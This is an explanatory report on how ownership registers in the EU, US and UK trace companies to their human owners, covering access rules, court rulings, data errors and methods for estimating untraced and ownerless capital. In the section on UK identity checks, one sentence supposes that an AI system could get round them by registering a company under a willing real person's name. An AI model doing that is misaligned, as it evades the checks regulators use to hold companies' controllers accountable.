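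These rules do not prevent every closed group. For example, eleven companies could each own 10 percent of each of the other ten. None would be another's subsidiary and none would exceed the French limit, yet the group would own all of its own shares. Somebody would have to put up the original capital and then give up the shares. Few investors would want to do that, but someone trying to create capital without an owner might. A researcher who finds that the matrix has no inverse should therefore look for the group responsible instead of dropping its members from the data.

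Almost closed groups can have the same human-held share but very different human-directed shares, depending on whether cross-held shares carry votes. Suppose two companies own 99 percent of each other and people own the remaining 1 percent of each. The formula gives a human-held share of 100 percent, which is correct because all profits that leave the pair go to those people. If the cross-held shares carried votes, the two sets of managers could keep each other in office whatever the human shareholders wanted. Under Delaware's voting rule, the people with 1 percent would have all the votes.

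### What the registers omit

The EU regulation requires register entries to include each owner's name, date of birth, address, nationalities and identity numbers, along with the nature and extent of their interest and the date it began. If the structure includes several companies, the entry must describe how they are related. It does not have to include the company's assets, debts or market value.

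The share of companies with known owners can be a very misleading estimate of the share of capital with known owners if the companies aren't weighted by value. For example, a register might list ten companies. Nine are worth 100,000 each and have one registered owner, while the tenth is worth 100 million and has thousands of small shareholders who aren't in the register. The register shows the owners of 90 percent of the companies but less than 1 percent of their combined value.

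Many entries also lack exact stakes. The British register records stakes in bands: more than 25 and up to 50 percent, more than 50 but less than 75 percent, and 75 percent or more. If Quinn's companies were British, the hotel company's entry would place the holding company's 60 percent stake in the middle band, and the holding company's entry would place Quinn's 80 percent stake in the top band. Multiplying the limits of the two bands puts Quinn's stake in the hotels between 37.5 and 75 percent, while the correct figure is 48 percent.

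The Commission's draft formats would help because they specify percentages with up to two decimal places. For complex structures, they also require a chart showing the companies' names and, where applicable, their registration numbers and percentage stakes. But a register could accept the chart as an uploaded file, so researchers might have to extract the numbers from images before putting them in a matrix.

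Small shareholders are the largest omission for widely owned companies. At most four people can each own 25 percent of a company's shares. The Commission has until July 2029 to assess whether it needs to set a lower threshold, normally no more than 15 percent, for kinds of company with a high risk of money laundering. Even a 15 percent threshold would miss Petra's 12 percent of the hotels and the ten people with 4 percent each. Some listed companies are exempt from registration, provided that only natural persons with voting rights control them and no other entity is part of their ownership structure.

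### Filling the gaps with other records

The most direct source for small stakes is the shareholder register, the list of legal owners that a company keeps. British private companies also file their shareholders' names and holdings with the public company registry. For the hotel company, this list would show the holding company's 60 percent and the ten people's 40 percent. The holding company's list would show Petra. Together, the two lists would account for all the equity, including the 52 percent whose owners are missing from the beneficial ownership register.

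Tracing owners through shareholder lists works much less well for listed companies, because their lists often contain custodian banks and other nominees. In the United States, the name on most listed shares is Cede & Co., a nominee for the central securities depository. Brokers and banks further down the chain record the investors' names, and a researcher without those records can often identify only the type of institution that holds the shares.

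Researchers can value each owner's stake from the company's annual accounts. If the hotel company's accounts show assets of 16 million and debts of 6 million, its book value is 10 million. Quinn's 48 percent is then worth 4.8 million, Petra's 12 percent 1.2 million, and the ten others' shares 4 million in total. These may be poor estimates of market value if the hotels have risen in price since the company bought them. A parent company's consolidated accounts already include its subsidiaries' assets, so adding the subsidiaries' own accounts would count those assets twice.

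Tracing a company to its owners is much easier when one register combines the relevant records, as Latvia's does. Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) recommends the Latvian company register as an example of good practice because it includes annual accounts and board members as well as beneficial owners, and displays the full chain of ownership. The register also has dates of birth and passport or identity numbers, so researchers can tell whether two entries with the same name refer to the same person.

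Legal Entity Identifiers, the 20-character codes that companies need for many financial transactions, help connect companies across borders. A public database of these codes records each company's direct and ultimate parents. A parent is a company that includes another in its consolidated accounts, which usually means it controls that company. The database would therefore connect the hotels to Quinn's holding company but would probably miss the 30 and 20 percent stakes in the two-company loop. It does not name the people at the end of the chain, though a company can report that it has no parent because natural persons control it. Many small firms have no code.

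Banks may have the best ownership charts, because EU law requires them to understand who owns and controls their corporate customers. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, completed its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) on 30 September. The draft sets out the information banks should collect and the sources they may rely on. Customer files are confidential, so outside researchers would at most get statistics based on them.

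Even after using all these sources, a researcher will not identify every owner, but can use the matrix to trace the unidentified owners' share too. Suppose in the two-company loop, records identify people as owners of only 40 percent of company 2, and nobody knows who owns another 30 percent. Entering this 30 percent as a separate column of direct stakes gives the following result.

| Ultimate claim | Company 1 | Company 2 |
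|---|---|---|
| Identified people | 87.2% | 57.4% |
| Ownerless foundation | 3.2% | 10.6% |
| Unidentified owners | 9.6% | 31.9% |

Company 1 has no unidentified direct shareholders, but almost a tenth of its value is untraced because of its links to company 2. Its human-held share is at least 87.2 percent, and would reach 96.8 percent only if all the unidentified owners were people.

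## Getting access to ownership registers in Europe and the United States

Tracing companies to the people who own them requires access to ownership records, and that access has become harder to get since 2022. In most of the EU, a member of the public now needs a reason connected with money laundering to search the registers. The US Treasury plans to delete most of the ownership data it collected, which outside researchers could never see. The UK still lets anyone download its register.

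### How Europe opened its registers and closed them again

The 2015 EU directive that created the registers gave access to public authorities and to businesses, such as banks, that have to check their customers. Anyone else had to show a "legitimate interest". The directive left each country to decide how to regulate this, according to *Legitimate interest 2.0* by the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International.

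A second directive, adopted in 2018, dropped the condition for companies and opened their entries to the general public. According to Open Ownership's *Striking a balance*, some countries still offered no public access, and others limited it to residents and nationals.

On 22 November 2022, the EU Court of Justice annulled the provision on public access. The cases came from Luxembourg, where owners had asked the register to hide their data. The court held that public access interfered disproportionately with the owners' rights to privacy and data protection, but accepted that journalists and civil society organisations have a legitimate interest in the data.

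Directive (EU) 2024/1640 brought back the legitimate-interest test, with detailed rules on who qualifies and what they can see, and gave member states three main deadlines. By 10 July 2025 they had to amend their existing laws so that people with a legitimate interest could use the registers. By 10 July 2026 they had to adopt the detailed rules. Most of the remaining provisions are due by 10 July 2027, when the new ownership tests also begin to apply. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* reports that the European Commission began proceedings against 11 member states for missing the first deadline.

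Someone who qualifies can see each beneficial owner's name, month and year of birth, country of residence and nationality, and the nature and extent of the person's interest in a company. Transparency International EU also lists entitlements to a description of the company's ownership structure, which a researcher needs to multiply stakes along a chain, and to ownership history, including for companies dissolved in the previous five years. Both would help in measuring capital.

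The five-year limit could distort long comparisons. Someone who first gets access in 2032 will have no right to see who owned a company that closed in 2026. If she reconstructs ownership in 2026 from the companies that survived, she will miss every firm that closed soon afterwards. Researchers who want to follow ownership over decades can reduce this problem by applying early and saving what the rules let them keep.

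### Applying for access

Since 10 November 2026, registers have had to answer a first application within 12 working days, a deadline they can extend by another 12. A successful applicant gets a certificate that lasts three years, and the register must answer later requests within seven working days.

These deadlines should be a large improvement. In 2025, Transparency International tried to get ownership data in 14 EU countries that already had a legitimate-interest procedure. Sweden gave access instantly and Belgium replied in less than a week, but France and Austria took around 20 days. Hungary took four months and then refused. Germany had not replied to a March request when the organisation published its results later that year.

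Many of the obstacles were mundane. Nearly all the online portals required an electronic identity card from an EU country, which excludes most foreign researchers. Spain's login did not work with any card. Lithuania required applicants for general access to fill in a form with more than 20 questions. None of the countries provided historical data, although the new directive has required them to since July 2026.

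France's register is among the easier ones to access. Service Public's *New conditions for access to the Beneficial Owners Register* (2025), a French government guide updated in April 2026, includes researchers "committed to financial transparency" among those who can use the register. They apply with documents showing their legitimate interest. In Transparency International's test, France charged nothing and gave successful applicants access to the whole register, whereas most countries required a separate request for each company.

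Estonia stopped publishing its beneficial ownership data as open files on 10 July 2026, according to the e-Business Register's *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026*. Users now need a contract with the register and authorisation from the Ministry of Finance. The ministry also decides who may use the API, which lets a computer program request many records. A researcher with API access could still collect data on a large scale.

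Malta's new rules took effect on the same day. Forvis Mazars' *Key updates to Malta's beneficial ownership framework introduced in 2026* explains that applicants must declare that their purpose relates to fighting money laundering or terrorist financing. They can appeal to a tribunal within 20 days if the registrar refuses. Malta also lets some companies whose shareholders are all individuals use their list of members instead of making separate ownership declarations. That list would be more useful for measuring capital, since it includes shareholders with small stakes.

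Italy is stricter. A&O Shearman's *Beneficial Ownership Register* (2026) explains that, under a decree in force since 9 January 2026, private applicants need a "direct, concrete and current" legal interest. They also need documented evidence that a company's beneficial owner differs from its legal owner. A researcher measuring how often the two differ would therefore need evidence of a difference at each company before seeing its data. In any case, Italy's highest administrative court suspended the register in 2024, and the suspension was still in place when the decree took effect.

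Latvia remained an exception at the start of 2026. Transparency International EU reported in February that its ownership data were still public.

### Two more cases at the EU Court of Justice

The Italian suspension came from a dispute over trust mandates, under which a trust company administers a client's assets in its own name while the client remains the owner. Italy required trust companies to report the people behind these mandates, and several companies sued. An Italian court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the rules were valid.

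The Court of Justice of the European Union largely sided with the Italian government on 21 May 2026. According to its press release, *Anti-money laundering* (2026), Italy may treat the mandates like trusts, and access based on a legitimate interest is compatible with the rights to privacy and data protection. Chambers of commerce may decide whether to hide an owner's data from the public. But if they refuse to hide it, a court must be able to protect the owner while it hears the case, and Italian law did not allow this.

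The ruling helps anyone tracing capital in Italy. If a trust company holds shares for a client, a share register may show only the trust company, but the mandate's entry in the ownership register can link the shares to the client. The ruling also makes the court unlikely to strike down legitimate-interest access the way it struck down public access.

The ruling is less helpful to researchers who don't study crime. Kanstinger (2026), in *ECJ*, explains that the court accepted outside access partly because it adds scrutiny and can help detect suspicious arrangements. The court also gave weight to the law's restriction of access to people concerned with money laundering, terrorist financing and related offences. A government that opened its register to all social scientists would need a different justification for the intrusion on privacy.

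Eight days later, on 29 May, a Luxembourg court referred a new case to the EU court. It concerns the exception that lets owners hide their data from everyone but authorities, financial institutions and some legal officials if disclosure would put them at disproportionate risk, for example of kidnapping or extortion. BSP, a law firm acting in the case, describes the questions in an article published by Chambers (2026). The Luxembourg court asks whether owners must prove a specific risk to themselves, or whether belonging to a particularly vulnerable group is enough. It also asks whether they can still hide data that are public elsewhere, and whether a risk to a state's security counts.

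The answer could considerably affect estimates of human-held capital. Very rich people might argue that their wealth makes all of them targets for kidnappers. If the court accepted that belonging to such a group is enough to have their details withheld, many of the largest holdings could disappear from the version of the register that researchers see. That version could still name the owners of nearly all companies but cover far less of the companies' total value.

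### Whether a study of capital would qualify

A researcher who studies how much capital people own, but not money laundering, would probably not qualify for access under the EU rules. The main test is in Article 12 of the directive, the European Union's *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024). Applicants must have a legitimate interest "in the prevention and combating of money laundering", the offences that generate the money, or terrorist financing. According to Transparency International, the directive presumes that academics have such an interest, but only if their work is connected with these subjects.

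Other applicants must show a legitimate interest and a connection with the specific companies they ask about. That makes a random sample impossible, because a researcher has no connection with randomly chosen companies. National rules can restrict access further. Ireland refused Transparency International's request because the request did not link the company to a convicted person or to assets in a high-risk country. Researchers could learn very little about ordinary Irish companies from a sample that met this condition.

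BSP notes that the directive does not define "legitimate interest", so a register might accept a broad study of hidden ownership. The offences that generate money to launder also include tax crimes, which would give a project estimating how much property people conceal from the tax authorities a reasonable case for access. Its results would be directly relevant to untraced wealth.

The crime-related part would have to be genuine. Registers can revoke access, and the directive provides for them to notify each other when they do, so a misleading application in one country could harm a researcher's chances in others. EU data-protection law generally treats statistical research as compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected personal data. This helps researchers who already hold the data lawfully, but it does not entitle anyone to obtain them.

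Working with a national statistical office may be a better route. The directive's list of authorities with direct access includes tax offices and police bodies but not statistical offices, but another EU law gives statistical offices a right to use administrative records to produce official statistics. An office could link the register to company accounts internally and publish only totals, such as the value of companies with no identified owner, so nobody outside would need to see a name. Whether an office can use its country's ownership register this way would depend on national law, and the office would also need the staff and the will to do it.

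Approved journalists, campaigners and academics can search the registers directly, but the directive's access rules do not give them a right to a bulk download, a copy of the whole register in one file, although member states have to keep their data in machine-readable form. Transparency International EU mentions downloadable files on companies in Lithuania and Slovenia, but these contain data about the companies, not their beneficial owners.

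Without a bulk download, a researcher has to work with a sample. If she picks 2,000 companies and each has two parent companies above it in the ownership chain, she needs 6,000 extracts. At the fees Transparency International found in 2025, these would cost €9,900 before tax in Germany, which charged €1.65 each, and €30,000 in Luxembourg, which charged €5. A funded project could afford this, and choosing more of the largest companies would cover much more capital for the same money. Showing a legitimate interest for all 6,000 extracts would be harder than paying for them.

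### The American register

The US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to help investigators find the people behind shell companies. Companies had to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The act's original exemptions included tax-exempt organisations, so most charitable foundations never had to report, although they are ownerless entities.

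FinCEN began accepting reports on 1 January 2024, and most companies had a year to file. In December 2024, a few weeks before the deadline, a federal court blocked the requirement. A second court did the same in January. Both orders had lapsed or been put on hold by late February 2025, and on 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not penalise American citizens or domestic companies for failing to report.

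Many companies had filed by then. The Treasury inspector general's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026) counts more than 16 million reports by the end of 2025. *Illicit Finance* (2026), from GAO, the audit office of Congress, counts about 16.4 million in March 2026 and estimates that the original rule covered 32.5 million entities. Even if every report came from a different entity, only about half of those covered had reported.

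An interim rule of 26 March 2025 then exempted all domestic companies. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to report, and they no longer had to name their American owners. GAO estimates that about 124,000 companies remained covered, while Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz put the number at about 20,000 in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. By either estimate, the rule exempted more than 99 percent of the companies originally covered.

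FinCEN made the exemption permanent with a final rule that took effect on 14 August 2026. It also said it would delete the information it had already collected about domestic companies and American individuals. Bisanz and colleagues explain that FinCEN expects to delete this information all at once, using evidence such as US passports and driving licences to identify Americans. It will not delete information about Americans in reports filed after 10 February 2027.

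The few reports that remain are hard to interpret. A foreign company owned entirely by Americans does not have to name any of them in its report, and a company that nobody owns could also file a report without naming an owner. A researcher could not tell from the missing names whether humans own all of a company or none of it.

### The Treasury's reasons and the critics'

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes beneficial ownership reporting as a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners and says that ending it does not compromise national security. The Corporate Transparency Act lets the Treasury exempt a class of companies if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to investigators. Banks must still identify the owners of many companies that open accounts,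 and Bisanz and colleagues report that FinCEN considers this an important safeguard. FinCEN has said it will revise the rule for banks too.

Critics say the Treasury's power to make exceptions does not allow it to cancel the law for nearly everyone. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in a federal court in Oregon on 27 October 2026. They also accuse FinCEN of failing to consult other departments properly and of announcing the deletion without warning or public comment. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) warns that the records might include evidence of unsolved crimes. The FACT Coalition's *H.R. 425 Would Effectively Repeal the Corporate Transparency Act*, a statement by a group that campaigns against illicit finance, argues that drug traffickers and fraudsters rely on anonymous shell companies.

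There is little evidence of how useful the reports were. GAO found that searches by the six law enforcement agencies in a pilot programme fell sharply in October 2024 and mostly stayed low. FinCEN blamed the lawsuits, changes to the programme and the interim rule, but the fall began two months before the first court order. That gives some support to the Treasury. But only a few agencies ever had access, and the database was less than a year old and far from complete, so the pilot was not a fair test of a finished register.

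The deletion is harder to defend than the exemption. Keeping old reports creates no paperwork for business owners, although it leaves their personal data exposed to leaks and misuse. The act also requires FinCEN to keep a company's information for at least five years after the company ceases to exist. The states argue that the plan breaks federal record-keeping rules and have asked the court to stop it. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the exemption remains in force during the case and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has started deleting reports.

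The act itself has survived so far. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 2025, according to Law360's *National Small Business United, et al v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*. MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear that case and another challenge in October 2026. A future Treasury could therefore require reports again without a new law.

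Congress might prevent that. In April 2026 a House committee voted 26 to 25 for a bill that would write the exemption for domestic companies into law. The bill had 193 co-sponsors, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *House panel backs repeal of BOI reporting by domestic companies*. The committee sent it to the full House, which appears not to have voted on it by early December. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

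Even if the states win, academics will not be able to use the database, because the act keeps it confidential and limits access mainly to law enforcement, regulators and Treasury staff, and to banks with the company's consent. FinCEN had given 28 of its own staff and contractors access for analysis, research and similar work. They could have counted, for example, how many people each appeared in the reports of hundreds of companies. Without the data, the government will not be able to produce such figures for 2024, when AI systems ran few if any companies, as a baseline for later years.

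For now, tax records are a better American source despite their gaps, because they include dollar amounts and the FinCEN reports do not. Researchers need special permission to use the tax records.

### The British register as an open alternative

The United Kingdom created its register of "people with significant control" through the Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015. Companies have had to send the information to Companies House, the public company registry, since June 2016. The EU court's 2022 ruling did not close the British register because the UK had already left the EU.

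Anyone can search the register online for free, without giving a reason. It shows each person's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence, contact address, the kind of control they have, and a broad range for the size of their stake. Companies House withholds the day of birth and normally the home address. People at serious risk of violence or intimidation can apply to have their details hidden.

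Companies House also publishes the entire register as a file, which it updates daily. Separate free files contain basic company information and many companies' accounts, and all the files use the same company numbers. A researcher studying hotels, for example, can select companies by industry code, find the people who control them and add up the companies' assets. She needs no permit and can check every company instead of a sample, but she would still have to estimate market values and avoid counting subsidiaries twice.

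A British company often has to name only the first company above it in the ownership chain that must disclose its own owners. If a hotel company belongs to a British holding company, its entry will normally name the holding company, and the researcher has to look up that company's entry to find a person. This is easy to automate with the full file. If the parent is an unlisted foreign company, the hotel company generally has to name anyone who has a majority stake in the parent.

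A company with nobody to report must file a statement to that effect. The standard wording distinguishes companies that believe they have no registrable person from those that have not finished looking and those that have found someone but cannot confirm the details. Only the first group could include ownerless entities. Most companies in that group are probably ordinary ones with five or more small shareholders, but a researcher could use the shareholder lists to rule those out and examine the rest.

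Companies listed on certain stock markets are exempt from the register because other rules require them to disclose their large shareholders. The tax authority keeps a separate trust register, which is not open to the public and has its own legitimate-interest test.

Past entries stay on a company's public record, with the dates when each person's control began and ended, so a researcher can reconstruct who controlled a company in a past year without having saved anything at the time. The daily file is less convenient for this because each version replaces the last, so anyone who wants to repeat a national estimate every year should keep copies.

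The table compares the three systems as they stood in early December 2026.

| | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Most companies, trusts and foundations | Foreign companies registered to do business there, and only their non-American owners | Most companies and some partnerships; trusts are in a separate register |
| Public access | People with a legitimate interest linked to fighting money laundering; a few countries may allow more | None | Anyone, free of charge |
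| Bulk download | No general right | None | Whole register, updated daily |
| History kept | Changes in ownership; dissolved companies for five years | Five years after a company ends, but the Treasury plans to delete data on Americans and domestic companies | Past entries since 2016, with dates |

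## Checking the registers and estimating what they miss

Anyone can download the British register, so outsiders can look for entries that cannot be true and compare the rest with other records. Elsewhere, journalists have copied registers page by page or obtained leaked documents. Most of this work is meant to catch criminals. Someone measuring capital can reuse it, but has to work out whether an owner's name is missing because the owner is hiding, holds too little to report, or does not exist.

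Suppose three companies worth 100 each register no owner. A businesswoman owns the first and hides her stake. Ten friends each own 10 percent of the second, which is below the reporting threshold. A charitable foundation owns the third. People ultimately own 200 of the 300, but a researcher would estimate 0 by counting only registered owners and 300 by assuming that people own every company.

Estimates based on registered names miss hidden owners and shareholders below the reporting threshold, which makes them too low. The error from small shareholders should stay fairly steady until the law changes the threshold, but the amount people hide varies with taxes and enforcement, and this variation can look like a trend in human ownership. If researchers fill gaps in the register by assuming a human owner, they count entities that have no owner, which makes the estimate too high. A nominee who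 stands in for another person doesn't affect the human-held share, although the register names the wrong owner.

### Entries that cannot be true

The simplest tests use only the register itself. Open Ownership's *Learning the lessons from the UK's public beneficial ownership register* reports that 2,160 people gave 2016 as their year of birth, and that others gave years as late as 9988. Many had probably typed the year they filled in the form. Companies House later added a prompt for owners who appeared to be under 16 or over 100. Wrong birth dates make it harder to tell apart people with the same name, but hardly affect estimates of how much people own.

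The anti-corruption group Global Witness ran a much larger check on the register as it stood on 1 March 2018. With volunteer data scientists from DataKind UK, it put more than 10 million company records into a database for tracing links between companies, people and addresses. It found that 87 percent of the companies covered by the rules had named a beneficial owner. It later repeated several of the tests.

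| Companies that | March 2018 | Later repeat |
|---|---|---|
| said they had no beneficial owner | 335,010 | 336,224 |
| named a foreign company as owner | 10,150 | 8,872 |
| had an owner who controlled over 100 companies | more than 9,000 | 6,711 |
| belonged to a circular structure | 328 | 487 |

A British company may name a foreign company as its owner only if the foreign company is listed on an approved stock exchange. In 2018, 10,150 British companies had named a foreign company from a country with no approved exchange, and 72 percent of these foreign companies had links to a secrecy jurisdiction.

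In a circular structure, company A names company B as its owner and B names A. Global Witness treats this as a breach of British company law, but some circles may be legal. If two companies each own 30 percent of the other, for example, neither is the other's subsidiary. Other circles could be filing mistakes or closed groups with no outside owner. Only a few hundred companies are in such structures, so someone could check them by hand, and they are a good place to start looking for capital without a human owner.

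Statements that a company has no beneficial owner are harder to judge, because a company with five equal shareholders can truthfully make one. Global Witness looked for addresses where these statements clustered. At addresses with more than 100 companies, an average of 3 percent said they had no beneficial owner, but at some addresses 99 percent did. At a business centre in Leeds, 95 percent of 1,157 companies did. Ownership split among ordinary small shareholders is unlikely to explain such clusters.

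Later filings can also show that an earlier statement was false. Ukraine's PrivatBank alleged in court that three British companies had received money from fraudulent loans. In 2017 all three stated that they believed they had no beneficial owner, but early in 2018 two of them named a Ukrainian man. Some false statements are innocent mistakes. In its first filing, a property company that belonged to the cabinet minister Jeremy Hunt and his wife reported no beneficial owner, although each had a stake of more than 25 percent, an error that a spokesman blamed on the accountant.

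A false statement high up in an ownership chain hides the owners of every company below it. Global Witness found 46,042 companies that were ultimately controlled by companies declaring that they had no owner, but that had not made this declaration themselves.

In a more recent analysis of 6.1 million entities, *Insights from the UK's People with Significant Control register*, Jofre and Knobel (2025) found that about 20 percent listed no individual owner. Many of these are subsidiaries that correctly name a parent company instead, so the figure is not an error rate. But some entries were plainly wrong. One entity listed 41 people, each with 25 to 50 percent of the votes, which adds up to at least 1,025 percent. If the register recorded exact percentages, a computer could reject such a filing immediately.

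### Compulsory identity checks

For most of its history, Companies House accepted whatever people filed. According to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026), the directors it listed included Jesus Christ and Darth Vader. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and beneficial owners have had to prove their identity through a government website or an authorised agent. Existing ones had to do the same over the next 12 months.

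Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that around 90 percent of live companies had complied with identity verification after a year. The registrar had verified more than 12 million appointments, counting a person who directs three companies three times. Verification led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and revealed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for beneficial owners. There was less than one correction per 100 appointments, so most of the verified entries probably already named real people.

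The people with the most to hide are more likely to be among those who have not complied with the identity checks. On 11 November, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements and another 11.4 percent were on a route to compliance or enforcement (Salvador, 2026, *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*). Spotlight on Corruption reports that 183,000 beneficial owners were in default in May. Companies House plans to mark overdue checks on the public register, which would let researchers estimate how much capital belongs to companies with unverified owners.

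Companies House has also been removing false information from its register. *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register* (2026), a British government announcement, says the agency had removed 151,000 company addresses since March 2024 to protect people whose addresses others had used.

An identity check establishes that a named person exists, but that person may still be a nominee. It also does not test a statement that a company has no owner. An AI system could no longer easily register a company under an invented human name, but it could still use the name of a willing real person. The checks do not yet cover limited partnerships, companies that act as directors, or the officers of companies that control other companies.

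### Comparing ownership registers with land records

Land records give a better test because they list owners independently. A 2022 British law requires most overseas companies that own land in the UK to register their beneficial owners. The Land Registry publishes a list of overseas companies that own property in England and Wales, and every company on that list should appear in the register.

Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023), in *Catch me if you can*, matched the two lists as they stood on 1 August 2023. They defined a beneficial owner as someone entitled to benefit from the property, whether or not they control it, which is very close to the ultimate claim in the human-held share. For 71 percent of 152,000 properties, essential information about these owners was missing or closed to the public. The government said the register had the narrower purpose of identifying who owns the overseas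 company and giving trust information only to the authorities. By that standard, information was missing for 31 percent of properties.

Matching owners to register entries also produces errors. Advani and colleagues found no entry for the owners of 15,000 properties, but estimated that only 9,000 to 13,000 of these belonged to companies that had broken the law. The others had entries under a misspelt or outdated name. Trusts left a much larger gap, affecting at least 69,000 properties. For 17,000 of those, nobody had to report the trust's details to any part of the government.

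Tax Policy Associates' *Who secretly owns Britain?* (2026) repeated the exercise with newer data on nearly 100,000 properties.

| What the register shows | Share of properties | Estimated value, billion pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial owner disclosed | 56% | 291 |
| Only trustees | 21% | 80 |
| No beneficial owner | 10% | 48 |
| A foreign company in place of a person | 5% | 22 |
| Nothing, because the owner has not registered | 8% | 13 |

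Tax Policy Associates' headline is that owners are hidden for 44 percent of the properties, worth about £190 billion. But the four categories without a disclosed owner add up to only £163 billion, or 36 percent of the total value. Neither figure is precise, because Tax Policy Associates multiplied the number of properties in each category by an average recent price, and it calls the resulting values illustrative.

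A missing name does not always mean that somebody is hiding. Korean institutional investors reportedly own the office building at 1 Poultry in the City of London, and Tax Policy Associates thinks it is probably correct that no individual appears in the register. Likewise, the trust category includes both family trusts and Jersey property unit trusts, through which many investors own commercial buildings together. Of 201 professional trustees in the register, 181 had never disclosed anyone behind them.

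Tax Policy Associates argues that a person who put property into a trust usually still influences the trustees and should therefore be registered. That would help measure the human-directed share, but the trust's beneficiaries hold the ultimate claim. A disclosed name can also mislead about who holds that claim. The investment firm Blackstone registers its chief executive, Stephen Schwarzman, for more than 1,000 properties because he has significant influence over the firm, but the investors in its funds have most of the claim on the buildings.

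High-value homes are more likely to belong to a rich family than to a pension fund, so missing names there are stronger evidence of hiding. *Hiding Property Ownership Through Offshore Structures* (Surak and Inkley, 2026) examined 6,120 homes worth over £1 million held by overseas entities. It found a named owner for 52 percent, while a further layer of companies or trusts obscured the owner for 28 percent.

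The proportion of buyers who say they have no beneficial owner has risen from 9 percent for purchases before 2023 to 19 percent in 2025. Tax Policy Associates suspects that weak enforcement has encouraged false statements, but the mix of buyers may also have changed. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2025) found in *The End of Londongrad?* that purchases by companies from tax havens fell relative to those by other foreign companies after the government announced the law. If shell companies with one secretive owner stopped buying, funds with many investors would make up more of the remaining purchases, and the proportion without a registrable owner would rise even if nobody lied. Shareholder lists for a sample of the 2025 buyers could show which explanation is right.

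Researchers can now learn more about the trusts. Mishcon de Reya's *Register of Overseas Entities* (2026) explains that, since 9 July 2026, members of the public applying for protected trust information no longer have to give the trust's name, which they often had no way of knowing.

### Copied registers and leaks

Journalists ran the best-known test in the EU. Transparency International EU's *OpenLux demonstrates the value of open beneficial ownership registers* (2021) describes how *Le Monde* and the reporting network OCCRP used a program to copy the entries for more than 140,000 companies from Luxembourg's register. The register's website let users look up one company at a time, but with their own copy the journalists could search for a person and find all the companies linked to that person.

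The EU court ruling of 2022 ended the open access that let outsiders check the registers, so checking now falls mainly to the registrar. Mondaq's *Luxembourg adapts its RCS and RBE legislations after CJEU ruling* describes new powers for Luxembourg's registrar to check entries regularly, fine companies for each day they fail to comply and strike them off the register. Researchers will depend on the registrar to publish what it finds.

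Leaked documents can reveal owners who don't appear in any register. In *Tax Evasion and Inequality* (2019), Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman matched Scandinavian tax records to names from two leaks, one from HSBC's Swiss bank and the other, the Panama Papers, from a Panamanian law firm. The richest 0.01 percent of households owned about half of the wealth hidden at HSBC. Such leaks are direct evidence that particular people hide capital, but a bank's customers are not a random sample of owners. For example, a service provider that specialised in secretive families would have few ownerless entities in its files, even if they were common elsewhere.

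### Following income through American partnerships

Tax records can sometimes trace ownership where registers fail. A US partnership reports to the tax authority how much of its profit or loss belongs to each partner, whether or not it pays the money out. The partners can be people, trusts, companies or other partnerships. A partnership can have any number of partners (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025). Businesses whose profits are taxed as their owners' income, including partnerships, earned 54.2 percent of US business income in 2011, up from 20.7 percent in 1980, according to PBS's *How firms avoid U.S. tax codes through pass-through businesses*.

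*Business in the United States* (2016), by Michael Cooper of the US Treasury and colleagues, linked the 2011 partnership forms to the partners' own tax records by taxpayer number. Suppose a partnership earns 100. It allocates 50 to Ana, 30 to another partnership and 20 to a taxpayer number that matches no record. The other partnership allocates 60 percent of its income to Ben and 40 percent to a Cayman Islands company. The links show that 68 of the 100 goes to people (50 to Ana and 18 to Ben), 12 to the Cayman company and 20 to an unknown partner.

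Even with tax records that outside researchers normally don't see, Cooper and colleagues could not trace about 30 percent of partnership income to its ultimate owner or to the partnership that first earned it. They could not classify the partners who received 20 percent of all partnership income, and 15 percent of the income was in partnerships that owned each other in circles.

Newer work has closed most of that gap. *Who Benefits from Partnership Flexibility?* (Love 2023) links tax returns from 2011 to 2020 into networks and follows profits and losses through long chains of partnerships. *Where in the World Does Partnership Income Go?* (Love 2026) identifies where 99 percent of reported partnership income went. Foreign owners, mostly in tax havens, received more than $1 trillion between 2011 and 2019.

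But the destination may not be a person. A Cayman company that receives partnership income may belong to a rich American, to thousands of pension savers or to a university endowment, which has no owners. Love finds patterns consistent with investment firms shielding their investors from taxes or reporting. A researcher estimating the human-held share should therefore count income as untraced if it can't be followed past a haven company. The 99 percent is also a share of income, and partnerships with valuable assets can report little income.

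### Estimating offshore wealth from the world's accounts

Economists can estimate the total wealth in tax havens without knowing who owns it, because every financial claim should appear twice in the world's accounts. If a French woman owns American shares through a French bank, the United States records a liability to foreigners and France records a foreign asset. If she keeps the shares at a Swiss bank, the United States still records the liability, but no country records the asset. Switzerland doesn't count the shares because they belong to a foreigner, and French statisticians don't know about them. This is partly why the foreign liabilities in official statistics add up to more than the foreign assets.

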